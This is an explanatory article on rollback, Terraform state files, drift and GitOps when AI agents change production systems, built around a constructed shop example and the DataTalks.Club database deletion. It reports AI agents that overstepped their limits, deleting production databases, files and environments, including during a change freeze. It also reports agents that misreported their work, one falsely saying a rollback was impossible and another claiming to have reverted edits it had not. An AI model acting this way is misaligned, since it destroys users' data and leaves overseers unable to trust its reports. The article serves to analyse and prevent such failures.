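# Deployment rollback and infrastructure-as-code state when AI agents change production systems

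## How production systems are changed, and what it means to undo a change

Rollback means returning a running system to an earlier version after a change has gone wrong. Engineers do it routinely. Some changes can be reversed with one command in a few seconds, others take a day and a backup, and a few have no command that reverses them. AI agents now make some of these changes. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands or calling tools, with or without a person approving each step. Agents release software, edit cloud settings and alter live databases, and some have destroyed what their users asked them to maintain.

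### Production and the three versions of an infrastructure

Production is the live system that real users depend on. Most teams also run a staging copy, where failures don't affect those users. A company that runs its production system in the cloud rents cloud resources from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). These resources include virtual machines, databases, networks, firewall rules, encryption keys, and load balancers, which spread incoming requests over several machines. The customer creates, changes or deletes a resource by sending a request to the provider's programming interface, or API, and a request to delete a database can be as short as a request to rename it.

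Engineers can send such requests by clicking in the provider's web console, by typing commands, or from their own programs. With infrastructure as code (IaC), the engineer instead describes the servers, networks and databases in text files, and a tool works out which requests would make the real resources match the text. To go from three machines to four, the engineer edits a number. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, put the market share of Terraform, the dominant tool of this kind, at 62%. Teams usually keep the files in Git, a version-control system that stores every earlier version. Engineers can go back to an earlier version of the text this way, but the infrastructure itself has no such history.

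Yang and colleagues describe three versions of the same infrastructure under Terraform. The configuration is the set of .tf files in which engineers describe the infrastructure they want. The state file, ending in .tfstate, is Terraform's record of which real resources it manages and their attributes when last checked. The live infrastructure is what currently exists at the provider, whether or not it matches the files.

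The live version is hard to inspect because the provider offers no central view of it, and an engineer has to know that a machine exists before asking about it. This is much of the reason for Terraform's state file, which links each name in the configuration to a real object. *Purpose of Terraform State*, a page by HashiCorp, the company that makes Terraform, gives the example of a machine called "foo" in the code and identified in AWS only as i-abcd1234. Early prototypes of Terraform had no state file and put labels on the resources instead, which failed because not every resource or provider supports labels. The state file also records which resources depend on one another. Terraform needs this record to destroy resources in the right order after an engineer deletes them from the configuration, because the configuration no longer describes them.

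The command "terraform plan" refreshes the state file from the provider, compares it with the configuration and lists the actions needed to make the infrastructure match the configuration. The command "terraform apply" then carries out those actions. The refresh covers only the resources already in the state file. It is slow on large infrastructures because each query takes hundreds of milliseconds and providers limit the number of queries, so some teams turn it off. According to HashiCorp, Terraform then assumes the cached state is accurate.

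The three versions can disagree in several ways. An engineer may have edited the configuration without applying it. The state file may be missing or outdated. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club ran Terraform's destroy command against an outdated state file and deleted the production database (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, 2026). Or somebody may have changed the live infrastructure directly, which produces drift, a difference between what is live and what the code describes. Such changes can be valid even though the configuration doesn't record them. Yang and colleagues learned from interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers make them to stop an outage immediately, to try ten values of a setting without writing and deploying code for each, or to turn on extra logging while they look for a bug.

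### Four ways of going back

"Rollback" is a loose word for at least four different actions.

Reverting a change means reapplying an earlier configuration or version, which must still be stored somewhere. In an example from Real Python, version 2.4.0 of a web application is deployed at 12:30 and starts failing. One command then restores version 2.3.1, which was healthy that morning, in 18 seconds.

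To restore is to bring back a lost object or lost data from a retained copy, as when someone recovers a deleted photo from a phone's "recently deleted" album. The copy does not contain anything written after it was made.

Compensating means taking a new action to offset an effect that cannot be removed. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* uses the standard example of a travel site that must cancel flights it has booked for a customer. The cancellation is a new transaction with its own business rules, and the customer may not get a full refund. Microsoft notes that the site cannot simply restore its earlier data, because doing so could overwrite changes other customers have made since. Compensation can also fail partway, so the system has to record its progress.

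Fixing forward means repairing a fault with a new change. The engineer Visser describes a team at a well-known internet site that preferred to work this way. When a release had a bug, developers debugged it in production, then built and shipped a new package, and they repeated the process if the fix contained another bug. Visser points out that fixing forward is sometimes the only strategy left.

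Practitioners distinguish between these differently. Alibaba Cloud's rules for changes separate a backward mode, which takes a system from state A to B and back to A, from a forward mode, in which a new change produces a state equivalent to A. In *Change Failure Detection*, documentation from the monitoring software company Datadog, a rollback means redeploying a previous version. Datadog counts a revert pull request (a code change that cancels an earlier one and ships as a new release) as a "rollforward", although users may see exactly the same behaviour return. By the definition above it is a revert, since it restores earlier text. *Fixing failures*, a chapter from a Manning book on infrastructure as code, states that "IaC doesn't support rollback." That is right in a strict sense, because applying last week's Terraform files is a new change that starts from today's infrastructure.

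Research on agents uses "rollback" just as loosely. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep a memory between tasks, counts only 27 of 435 works with any rollback mechanism, and warns that this count combines different things: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion. An operator who hears "we can roll it back" therefore can't tell whether a command is ready, there is a backup from last night, or someone will have to write to the customers.

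### Definitions and effects

Distinguishing definitions from effects clears up much of this confusion. A definition specifies how the system should be, such as which version should run, how many machines it should have, and how long a program should wait for an answer. An effect is something that happened while a definition was in force, such as a row written to a database, an email sent, a card charged or a file deleted.

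Suppose a shop releases software that miscalculates a discount, and somebody notices forty minutes and 300 orders later. Reverting to the old version takes seconds and fixes the calculation for new orders, but the 300 existing orders are still in the database at the wrong price, and some customers have already received a confirmation. A deployment tool cannot decide whether to issue a refund, send a further invoice or let an order stand, so somebody must make that choice for each one.

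*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email store that lets its human operators recover from their own mistakes. The operator rewinds the system to an earlier point and repairs it, and the software then replays everything users have done since. A user might already have read a message that the repaired history no longer contains, so the software also tracks such inconsistencies and compensates for them. Brown and Patterson report that the performance overhead was small and that a single disk could hold days or weeks of the log. But they had to adapt their general framework to email, and the compensation that suits a mailbox would not work for a bank.

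Some effects cannot be undone by any of these methods. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, a blog post on agents that break things, gives the example of an email that the wrong recipient has already read. Other effects can be undone only if someone prepared for them with a backup, a log of operations written before they run, or stored versions that nothing overwrites. The same command can therefore be reversible in one system and irreversible in another. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tool calls into classes of reversibility and reports controlled experiments in which recovery depended on what state had been captured and what had changed since. Microsoft advises designers to mark the irreversible steps in a workflow and to run them only after every important check has succeeded.

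### What is different when an agent makes the change

Human operators also delete the wrong database, and Brown and Patterson built their tool for them. Agents do much the same work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering made up nearly half of a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. One of the riskier groups of calls deployed fixes to live web applications. When Anthropic had its model Claude grade the calls, about 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These averages are only partly reassuring, because 0.8% is still one call in 125, and Claude graded calls one at a time, so the count could miss a sequence that does harm only as a whole.

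Speed is the most obvious difference between changes made by agents and changes made by people. In September 2026 a developer reported that a coding agent, cleaning out a test folder, had deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point somewhere else, here to the developer's working files. The deletion also destroyed Git's stored copies on the same computer, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer retrieve their contents. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the mechanism is ordinary. A person deleting folders by hand would have had more time to notice the mistake.

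Agents also take more steps between reviews. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. New users of Claude Code, its coding product, let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, which suggests they were watching. But interrupting an agent doesn't undo the steps it has already taken, so it matters a good deal whether those steps are reversible.

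An agent can also act confidently on a wrong picture of the system. Vanlightly describes how one agent, Gemini CLI, tried to create a folder, failed, carried on as if it had succeeded, and then destroyed a user's files by moving them one by one into the folder that did not exist. By Amazon's own account, one of its retail outages in early 2026 involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The extent of AI's role in the other outages is disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but that the phrase was gone before the meeting.

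A similar dispute surrounds an AWS interruption in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times account, in which engineers let Amazon's agent Kiro make changes, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames user error, saying a misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any tool. Both accounts may be true. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which would be sensible in either case.

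An agent can also be wrong about whether a change can be undone or has been undone. In July 2025 an agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database during a declared change freeze, then told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback worked. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that edited a production configuration file against explicit instructions and then claimed to have reverted the edits when it had not. The study confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 issues that users of coding tools had filed on GitHub. It rated 326 of them high or critical, and 134 involved destructive operations. These figures show what failures look like but not how common they are, because people file issues when something has gone wrong.

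At the company PocketOS, an agent deleted a database volume along with the backups on it. Kaya and colleagues observe that in this case, as in the Replit and DataTalks.Club cases, the agent's instructions did not stop it and the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach.

### A constructed example

The following case is invented. An online shop has a slow checkout, and an engineer asks an agent with access to production to speed it up. Between 14:00 and 14:20 the agent makes six changes:

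1. It deploys a new version of the checkout application.
2. It shortens a timeout, the setting for how long the checkout waits for the payment company to answer.
3. It drops a column from the orders table in the database, because the column looks unused.
4. It replaces the load balancer by editing the Terraform configuration and applying it.
5. It opens a firewall rule by hand, with a direct command to the cloud provider.
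6. It deletes an old encryption key that nothing appears to need.

The agent's log lists all six commands in order, but the shop's other records cover some changes better than others. The load balancer appears in the configuration, in the state file and at the provider. The firewall rule is live but appears in neither the configuration nor the state file. The application version and the timeout are definitions whose earlier values somebody may have kept. The agent removed the column and the key, and the log contains only the commands that removed them.

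At 16:00 customers begin to complain about failed payments, and the engineer tells the agent to roll everything back. The shop has taken 400 orders since 14:00.

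## Terraform state files and the limits of reverting to earlier code

In the shop example, the agent replaced the load balancer through Terraform, so the engineer can see which lines of the configuration it edited and restore the old ones in a minute. Getting the old load balancer back is harder because of how Terraform turns configuration into requests to the provider and what its state file leaves out.

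### What Terraform does during a plan and an apply

After Terraform refreshes the state file and compares it with the configuration, its plan can propose to create an object, change it in place, destroy it, or replace it by destroying it and creating another. A single replacement appears in the summary at the end of the plan as "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy".

According to HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*, Terraform begins an apply by locking the state so that no other Terraform run can change it. It then makes a plan, prints it and waits for somebody to type "yes". Once approved, it carries out the actions, in parallel where possible and in sequence where one resource depends on another. It then writes the results to the state file, releases the lock and reports what it changed.

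An engineer can skip Terraform's prompt for a "yes" by saving a plan to a file and applying the file later, since Terraform treats passing it a plan file as approval. The -auto-approve option also skips the prompt, even when the plan deletes things, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. An agent running commands unattended is likely to use one of these methods, because the prompt would otherwise stop it.

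A saved plan can also go out of date. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the reader plans to upload a file to a storage bucket, deletes the bucket by hand, and then applies the saved plan. The upload fails, and the state file still lists the missing bucket. A new plan detects the deletion and proposes creating both the bucket and the file. The tutorial rightly counts this as a recovery, but the new bucket has a different generated name, and Terraform would not have restored anything else the old one contained. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, automatically discards a saved plan if the state changes before anyone confirms it (HashiCorp describes this for runs started from the command line). That wouldn't have caught the tutorial's case, because deleting a bucket by hand doesn't change the state.

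When an action fails partway through an apply, Terraform logs the error, records whatever it has already changed, unlocks the state and exits. It does not reverse the actions that succeeded.

### What the state file holds, and where teams keep it

The state file is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Each entry gives a resource's type, its name in the configuration and the attributes Terraform last read from the provider. In a sample from HashiCorp's *Manage workspace state*, the entry for one subnet (a slice of a private network) includes its AWS identifier, its availability zone, its tags, the network it belongs to and the resources it depends on. The file also has a "lineage", which identifies the series of state files it belongs to, and a "serial", a number that rises as the state changes.

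For a database, the state file records details such as size, software version and address, but none of the rows. It can hold secrets, which is one reason HashiCorp advises against keeping it in Git. It also doesn't hold enough to rebuild the configuration. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Apply previous state file or undo plan*, a user named thenom wanted a deployment pipeline that, after a failed apply, would ignore the .tf files and make AWS match a saved copy of the state. Another participant, apparentlymart, answered that Terraform uses state only to supplement the configuration, by tracking what the configuration cannot express.

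By default, Terraform keeps the state in a file, terraform.tfstate, on the computer where it runs, next to a backup of the previous version. HashiCorp's *State* warns that losing the file means losing the state. Most teams therefore keep it in remote storage, such as an Amazon S3 bucket, where everyone's runs start from the same record.

Storing Terraform state remotely doesn't automatically lock it, so two runs can change it at once, for instance when an engineer and an agent are both fixing the same outage. In the S3 backend, locking is off by default and can be turned on with `use_lockfile`. AWS's *Backend best practices* recommends this option, available since Terraform 1.10.0, over the older method, which uses a separate database table and which HashiCorp plans to remove. Even with locking turned on, a run can skip the lock with `-lock=false`.

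Versioned storage keeps earlier copies of the state file. HashiCorp highly recommends turning on versioning for S3 buckets, to recover from accidental deletions and human error. HCP Terraform keeps a history automatically, links each state version to the run and the Git commit that produced it, and displays the differences between versions. This history is useful for working out what an agent changed, but an engineer can't use it to recover the contents of anything the agent destroyed.

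### Empty, stale and wrong state files

With an empty state file, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration, because it has no record that any of it exists. When the plan is applied, some requests fail because the provider doesn't allow two objects with the same name. The others succeed and create duplicates.

A stale state file is less of a problem if Terraform refreshes it, because the refresh corrects outdated settings and detects objects that no longer exist. But if another run created objects after somebody copied the file, the copy doesn't list them, and Terraform plans to create them again. With the refresh turned off, the plan may be incomplete or incorrect, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*.

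Using the wrong state file is the most dangerous mistake. If an object appears in the state but not in the configuration, Terraform treats it as removed from the code and plans to destroy it, as HashiCorp explains. Loading project A's state with project B's configuration therefore produces a plan to destroy project A. The "terraform destroy" command, whose prompt reads "There is no undo," targets every object in the state, whatever the configuration contains.

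Terraform guards against overwriting state with a wrong or outdated file only when the file is uploaded with "terraform state push". That command refuses the upload if the file's lineage differs from that of the existing state or if the existing state has a higher serial. HashiCorp's *terraform state push command* advises against the -force flag, which turns both checks off. Copying a file over terraform.tfstate in a local folder bypasses the command, so neither check should apply, though HashiCorp doesn't discuss this case.

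### Two operations that people call a Terraform rollback

HashiCorp states that Terraform has no native rollback or undo command, and offers two procedures instead.

The recommended procedure is to revert the code. The engineer finds the last good commit, uses Git to create a new commit that undoes the bad one, runs a Terraform plan, reads it and applies it. Terraform then moves the live infrastructure towards what the old code describes.

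HashiCorp recommends restoring an earlier state file only when the current one is corrupted or no longer matches the infrastructure. The engineer replaces the current file with an older version from storage, which changes nothing at the provider. Harness, a software delivery company, offers this as a button, and its *Roll back workspace state* feature carries a prominent notice that the rollback does not modify infrastructure. If the team keeps its state in its own S3 bucket, the button changes only the copy that Harness displays, not the real state file.

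Suppose the agent's edit to the shop's load balancer also changed its name from shop-lb to checkout-lb, and that this forced Terraform to replace the load balancer. The letters stand for the identifiers the provider assigns.

| | Configuration | State file | Live infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's change | shop-lb | shop-lb, A | shop-lb, A |
| After the agent's apply | checkout-lb | checkout-lb, B | checkout-lb, B |
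| If the engineer then restores the old state file | checkout-lb | shop-lb, A | checkout-lb, B |
| If the engineer instead reverts the code and applies it | shop-lb | shop-lb, C | shop-lb, C |

Restoring the state file leaves customers on load balancer B, but Terraform's record now points to A, which no longer exists. On the next plan, Terraform fails to find A and proposes to create checkout-lb. AWS should reject this because a load balancer with that name already exists. If the engineer restores the state and also reverts the code, Terraform creates a new shop-lb, while B keeps running outside Terraform's management and still incurs charges. HashiCorp warns that replacing state can leave "orphaned or duplicated infrastructure resources", and its support staff add that a state file that doesn't match the configuration may cause unintended changes on later runs.

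An agent asked to "roll back Terraform" could easily pick the wrong one of these operations. After seeing the command succeed and the older version marked as current, it could mistakenly report that it had undone the change. Running a plan afterwards exposes the error, and both HashiCorp and Harness tell users to do this.

### Why the old code may not bring back the old system

In the table's last row, the load balancer has its old name and settings but a new identifier, C. Reverting the code created a similar load balancer, which is good enough for many purposes. The differences matter when something else depended on the original.

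Terraform can change some attributes of a running resource, but it has to replace the resource to change those the provider fixes at creation. The AWS reference for CloudFormation, Amazon's own infrastructure-as-code tool, lists a load balancer's name as one of the fixed attributes. Renaming a load balancer therefore requires a new one, and changing the name back requires another. By default, Terraform destroys the old object before it creates the new one, so the shop would lose its load balancer twice, once during the agent's apply and once during the rollback. In HashiCorp's tutorial, Terraform takes 40 seconds to destroy a small virtual machine and 42 seconds to create its replacement, which has a different instance ID.

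New objects also get new addresses. AWS assigns a load balancer's public network name at creation, and the name includes a number, as AWS's *Internal Classic Load Balancers* shows for the older Classic type. If the shop's Terraform code also manages the web address that points to the load balancer, the same apply will update it. If somebody pasted the load balancer's address into a partner's settings or a manually kept record, that entry now points to nothing. In *Load Balancer*, a reference page for its managed service, AWS tells customers to move such records to a new location before they delete the load balancer. The possibility that someone else could take over the old name is a separate danger, which belongs with deleted names and addresses.

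Going back to an earlier configuration doesn't necessarily reverse settings that were never in the code, because Terraform often ignores what the configuration doesn't mention. Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2023), in *Simplifying Cloud Management with Cloudless Computing*, give the example of a virtual machine that somebody has modified with custom network settings. Similarly, the firewall rule that the shop's agent opened by hand stays open however many commits the engineer reverts. Input values may also be missing from the code, since an engineer can type them on the command line when running a plan, and Git never stores them.

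Even code that captures everything can produce a different result later. The configuration in HashiCorp's tutorial gives its machines the most recent Ubuntu image that matches a pattern, not a specific image, so applying the same code a month later could select a newer one. This is an inference from how the lookup works, and HashiCorp doesn't present it as a rollback problem. Reproducing last month's machines would require recording the exact image.

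A revert can also remove settings that Terraform needs to destroy a resource. Suppose a commit adds the first resource from a new provider, such as a monitoring company, along with the settings for connecting to it. Reverting the commit removes both from the code, but the resource remains in Terraform's state. Terraform must then destroy the resource without the settings it needs to connect to the company. In the forum thread, apparentlymart gives this as one of several cases in which switching back to old code fails outright.

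An apply that fails partway is harder to roll back because it leaves the system in a condition that no commit describes. If Terraform destroyed shop-lb and then hit an account limit while creating checkout-lb, the shop has no load balancer. Reverting the code gives Terraform the right target, but the request to recreate shop-lb may hit the same limit. HashiCorp advises finding and fixing the cause before applying again, and the cause may lie outside Terraform.

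The most serious loss is data inside a replaced resource. The shop can accept a replacement load balancer because the old one held no data that matters here. But if an edit forces Terraform to replace a database, the new one starts empty unless the configuration tells AWS to fill it from a retained copy, and reverting the edit replaces the empty database with another empty one. Re-applying an earlier configuration restores settings but does not reliably restore stored data, although HashiCorp's support article says that it effectively restores the infrastructure to its previous state.

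### Attempts at a real rollback

In reply to the warnings in the forum thread, thenom made a fair argument for automation. Thenom pointed out that many bad changes, such as a mistake in a network or security setting, destroy nothing, and that automatically reverting to the previous version would end those outages sooner than a person could. Even after a destructive change, a system put back roughly as it was would be easier to repair than one stuck halfway.

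apparentlymart then sketched a procedure that partly addresses this. After every successful apply, the pipeline records the commit. If a later apply fails, the pipeline checks out the last recorded commit and creates a plan without applying it. A program written by the team reads the plan in machine-readable form and decides whether it is safe. If it is, the pipeline applies it. Otherwise, the pipeline raises an error and calls for a person. He left the definition of "safe" to the team because it depends on their system. A sensible first rule, which he doesn't state, would be to refuse any plan that destroys or replaces something that stores data. This rule also applies to changes an agent proposes.

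Qiu and colleagues described the general problem early, in a position paper without experiments, written for a networking research workshop. They observe that a rollback can't simply fetch the previous state, work out the difference and change everything back, because some modifications can't be reversed in the way people made them. They propose that a tool should identify such modifications, destroy the affected resources and deploy them again, redeploying as little as possible. The tool should also work out a reliable rollback plan before it makes any update, and keep a "time machine", a record that links each past configuration to the infrastructure it produced.

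Parts of this exist. HCP Terraform links state versions to commits, which provides much of the time machine's index, though only for what state files record. NSYNC, a research system Yang and colleagues presented in 2025, addresses the settings missing from the code by bringing changes made outside the code back into the configuration. Terraform itself still largely fails to meet the requirement for a tested rollback path before a change begins. HashiCorp still tells engineers to write the revert, read the plan and judge it themselves.

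CloudFormation comes closer than Terraform to a full rollback. It runs inside AWS and keeps its own record of each group of resources, or stack, so the customer has no state file to lose. If a step in an update fails, CloudFormation by default returns the whole stack to its last working template. It can do this for replaced resources because it usually creates the new object first, points everything at it, and deletes the old one only after the rest of the update has succeeded. If an update that replaced the shop's load balancer failed, the original would still be running at its original address. Both objects have to exist at once, so a fixed name can block the update. AWS warns that if a template gives the load balancer a fixed name, CloudFormation can't make any update that requires a replacement unless the template also specifies a new name.

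This rollback can also fail, because it makes further requests to the same provider. Someone may have deleted a resource that the old template needs without using CloudFormation, or the account may have lost a permission or reached a limit. The stack then enters the UPDATE_ROLLBACK_FAILED status and accepts no ordinary updates. An operator can fix the cause and tell CloudFormation to continue the rollback, or tell it to skip the resources that failed. CloudFormation marks skipped resources as complete even though they may not match the template, which leaves the operator with a record that disagrees with the live system, like a Terraform user with the wrong state file.

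CloudFormation's automatic rollback also responds to failed updates, but the shop agent's update succeeded. Teams can attach alarms that trigger a rollback for up to three hours after an update. After that period and the clean-up, teams must apply the old template as a new change to go back, with the same limits as in Terraform.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion, 26 February 2026

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning, in which its founder, Alexey Grigorev, teaches Terraform. His post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, is the main source for what happened, and he gave further details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. *Incident 1424* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, is based on his post and one news article. No independent investigation has confirmed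 his account, but he had little reason to make himself look worse than he was.

Grigorev wanted to move another project's website to AWS. His agent, Claude Code, suggested a separate Terraform setup for the site, but he chose to add it to the one that already ran the course platform, to share a private network and save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. At about 10 pm he let the agent run a plan and then an apply.

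At that point Terraform had no state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers and assumed that the state was in remote storage, but it was still on the old machine. Terraform therefore started creating the whole platform again. In the interview he recalled that the plan listed about a hundred resources, when he had expected five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission checks, so the apply had begun while he was still taking in the number. He cancelled it, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

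The interrupted run left a second state file on the new computer. Given how Terraform normally works, that file would have listed only the duplicates, so running "terraform destroy" at that point would have removed only them. This is an inference, but it fits Grigorev's own explanation.

Grigorev asked the agent to identify the duplicates through AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from the old computer, including the original state file, and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing. Terraform's record now described the live course platform.

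The agent then had trouble with its deletions and proposed "terraform destroy" as cleaner and simpler, reasoning that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them. This reasoning fit the state file that had been in place a little earlier, but not the current one. Grigorev found it logical and let the command run, with automatic approval, at about 11 pm. Terraform destroyed everything the current file listed: the database, the private network, the cluster that ran the application, the load balancers and the bastion host through which engineers log in.

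Locking would not have helped, since only one run was active at any time. The lineage check might have, because Terraform gives a fresh state its own lineage, so the two files should not have matched. But that check applies to "terraform state push", and the agent had unpacked files into a folder instead. The best chance to stop the deletion was the list that Terraform prints before a destroy, which would have included the production database by name.

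Grigorev was not alarmed at first, because AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 am. But the snapshots were gone too. The AWS console still showed the event recording that night's backup, but clicking on it didn't lead to a snapshot. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS replied in about 40 minutes. It confirmed that the deletion request had covered the database and all its snapshots, but its staff had found one snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. After a call of 40 to 60 minutes, they escalated the case internally.

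While he waited, he rebuilt the network and the other parts fairly quickly with Terraform and merged several load balancers into one. Old code can restore infrastructure like this, but no Terraform file could recreate the homework, projects and leaderboards from two and a half years of courses, which were in the database.

AWS restored the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev created a new database from it and counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone. If this was the 2 am snapshot, it would have lacked whatever students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion, a loss he doesn't mention. He was lucky, because he had not known that AWS held this copy and had no command to retrieve it. Other customers shouldn't plan on a similar recovery.

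Grigorev afterwards moved the state file to S3, which removes the original cause because a new computer would find the existing record. That change alone would not have limited what the destroy command could delete, since production and the new site would still have shared one state. In the interview he said he had since given the new site its own Terraform project, which does limit the command. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS.

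His backups no longer depend on the database or on Terraform. He keeps versioned copies in S3 and tests the nightly backup by restoring it. At about 3 am, a small program builds a new database from the 2 am backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and another runs a simple query to check that it works. The new database then stays switched off but available until the next night's copy replaces it. This test matters at least as much as the extra storage, because before the incident he had assumed his backups would be there and had never tried a full restore.

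In his post he also said that agents would no longer execute Terraform commands. The agent may generate a plan, but he reads it and runs the commands himself. He blames himself rather than the agent for the deletion, saying that he removed the last safety layer by delegating plan, apply and destroy. In the interview he said that an agent should have no route to production at all, and that a team should use separate AWS accounts for development and live systems, though he has kept a single account for his one-person project and accepts the risk.

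## Drift and GitOps: automatic reversal of changes made outside the code

Terraform compares the code with the live infrastructure only when somebody runs it. If an agent changes a live resource directly between runs, the resulting drift lasts until somebody either overwrites the change by applying the code, which suits a mistake, or adds the change to the code, which suits a fix the system still needs.

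If an agent enlarges a virtual machine without updating the Terraform code, the next plan will include shrinking it back to the size in the code. Whoever applies that plan, perhaps weeks later during unrelated work, will undo the agent's change. If the system has come to depend on the larger machine, this can cause an outage.

A plan also misses resources that somebody created outside Terraform, because it covers only those in the state file. Yang and colleagues point out that engineers have to find these resources themselves by searching audit logs, tickets and several cloud regions. Some commercial products, such as Firefly and Env0, repeatedly scan the whole cloud account instead. This can find unmanaged resources, but it requires constant queries and may run into the provider's limits.

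### The GitOps loop

In GitOps, a continuously running program does the comparison. The team keeps a description of the system in a Git repository, and the program changes the live system to match it. Argo CD and Flux, two widely used programs of this kind, work on Kubernetes, which runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes represents each part of an application as an object. For example, a Deployment object specifies the version to run and the number of copies, or replicas. Engineers describe these objects in text files called manifests, and they can also edit the live objects directly with a command-line tool, kubectl.

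In each loop, the program polls Git for the latest commit and compares the manifests with the live objects. Argo CD marks the application as synced or out of sync, while Flux sends the manifests to Kubernetes as a dry run, which reports what would change without changing it. The program then syncs by applying the manifests. Self-healing means syncing because somebody changed the live objects, even though Git has no new commit. Pruning means deleting live objects whose manifests are no longer in Git.

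Teams can turn several of these steps on or off. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* and Flux's *Kustomization*, named after the object that applies a set of manifests, describe quite different defaults.

| | Argo CD | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Time between checks | 2 minutes, plus a random delay of up to 1 minute | The team must choose; the documentation's example uses 5 minutes for Git and 10 for the cluster |
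| Applies new commits by itself | Only with automated sync on | Yes |
| Reverses manual edits | Only with self-healing on, then after 5 seconds | Yes, at each interval |
| Deletes objects removed from Git | Only with pruning on | The team must choose yes or no |

If a team installs Argo CD and turns on only automated sync, Argo CD deploys commits but doesn't promptly reverse an agent's manual edits. By default, it also tries to sync each commit only once, so if a sync fails, the application can keep differing from Git until somebody intervenes.

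Some differences from Git are legitimate, because other programs change live objects as part of their work. An autoscaler adds replicas when traffic rises, and a GitOps program may then remove them because Git specifies fewer. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) recounts a case from a cluster where Git specified many more replicas than the autoscaler's target. At every interval Flux added replicas, which required a new machine. The autoscaler then removed them, and the machine sat idle until the cluster shut it down. The repeated cycle became a serious incident.

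Teams can avoid this by telling the program to ignore certain fields. Flux added this option for individual fields in August 2026. Previously, a team had to exempt the whole object or turn off drift correction for the whole set. Argo CD has a similar setting, but by default it affects only the comparison between Git and the live cluster. According to Argo CD's *Sync Options*, the next sync still applies the value from Git unless the team also turns on RespectIgnoreDifferences. An unrelated commit could reset the number of replicas during a traffic peak.

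An ignored field is also harder to roll back. If an agent changes it with kubectl, Flux keeps the agent's value. If another program controls the field, changing the value in Git has no effect, so reverting a commit doesn't restore the old value.

### The firewall rule opened by hand

The shop's agent created its firewall rule by 14:20 with a direct command to the cloud provider. The shop's Terraform code describes each rule as a separate resource, and Terraform did not create the agent's rule, so the rule will not appear in any plan. If the code instead listed every permitted connection as an attribute of the firewall, the next plan would show the extra one and its removal.

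Argo CD and Flux wouldn't remove the rule either, because they compare Kubernetes objects and this rule exists only at the cloud provider. They could reverse the change if the agent had instead opened a connection inside the cluster, where Kubernetes keeps firewall rules in objects called network policies. If the agent edited a policy that the team keeps in Git, Argo CD with self-healing would restore it in a few seconds, and Flux with a ten-minute interval would restore it within about ten minutes. Argo CD without self-healing would show the application as out of sync and leave the connection open. The next commit would probably close it, because by default a sync applies every object in the application, including those the commit didn't touch.

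If the agent created a new policy, neither program would delete it, because pruning applies only to objects that the program manages. Argo CD's *Orphaned Resources Monitoring* describes a feature, off by default, that lists objects belonging to no application but only warns about them. The feature can slow Argo CD down considerably in a cluster with many such objects. Kubernetes allows any connection that at least one policy permits, so the agent's extra policy would keep the connection open even though every object described in Git was correct.

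Closing the connection restores the defined configuration but does not undo what happened while it was open. By 16:00 the shop's rule had been in place for at least 100 minutes, and removing it would not recover any customer records copied in that time. A shorter interval reduces the exposure, but engineers can only find out from the access logs whether anyone connected. Automatic correction may make them less likely to check, since anyone who inspects the cluster later will find the connection closed. The agent might also reopen the connection if it treats the loss as a fault and repeats its command.

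### When the mistake is in Git

GitOps has an advantage for teams that use agents, because the agent doesn't need access to the live system. Argo CD's documentation makes this point about deployment pipelines, which only have to commit to the repository. A team can likewise let an agent propose commits without giving it credentials for the cluster. The repository then records every change the agent makes and keeps the earlier version to return to.

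With automated sync on, however, anyone who can write to the branch that Argo CD watches can change production. Suppose the shop's agent had shortened the payment timeout in a commit. Argo CD would apply it within about three minutes. If an engineer saw payments failing and corrected the live value by hand, Argo CD, with self-healing on, would put the agent's value back about five seconds later. A reviewer other than the agent therefore has to check its work before the commit reaches that branch.

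Pruning makes a mistaken commit more dangerous because removing a text file then deletes a live object. An agent tidying a repository may remove a manifest that looks unused, much as the shop's agent dropped a column that looked unused. Terraform would list the deletion and require approval unless somebody had turned the prompt off, but automated pruning has no such prompt by default.

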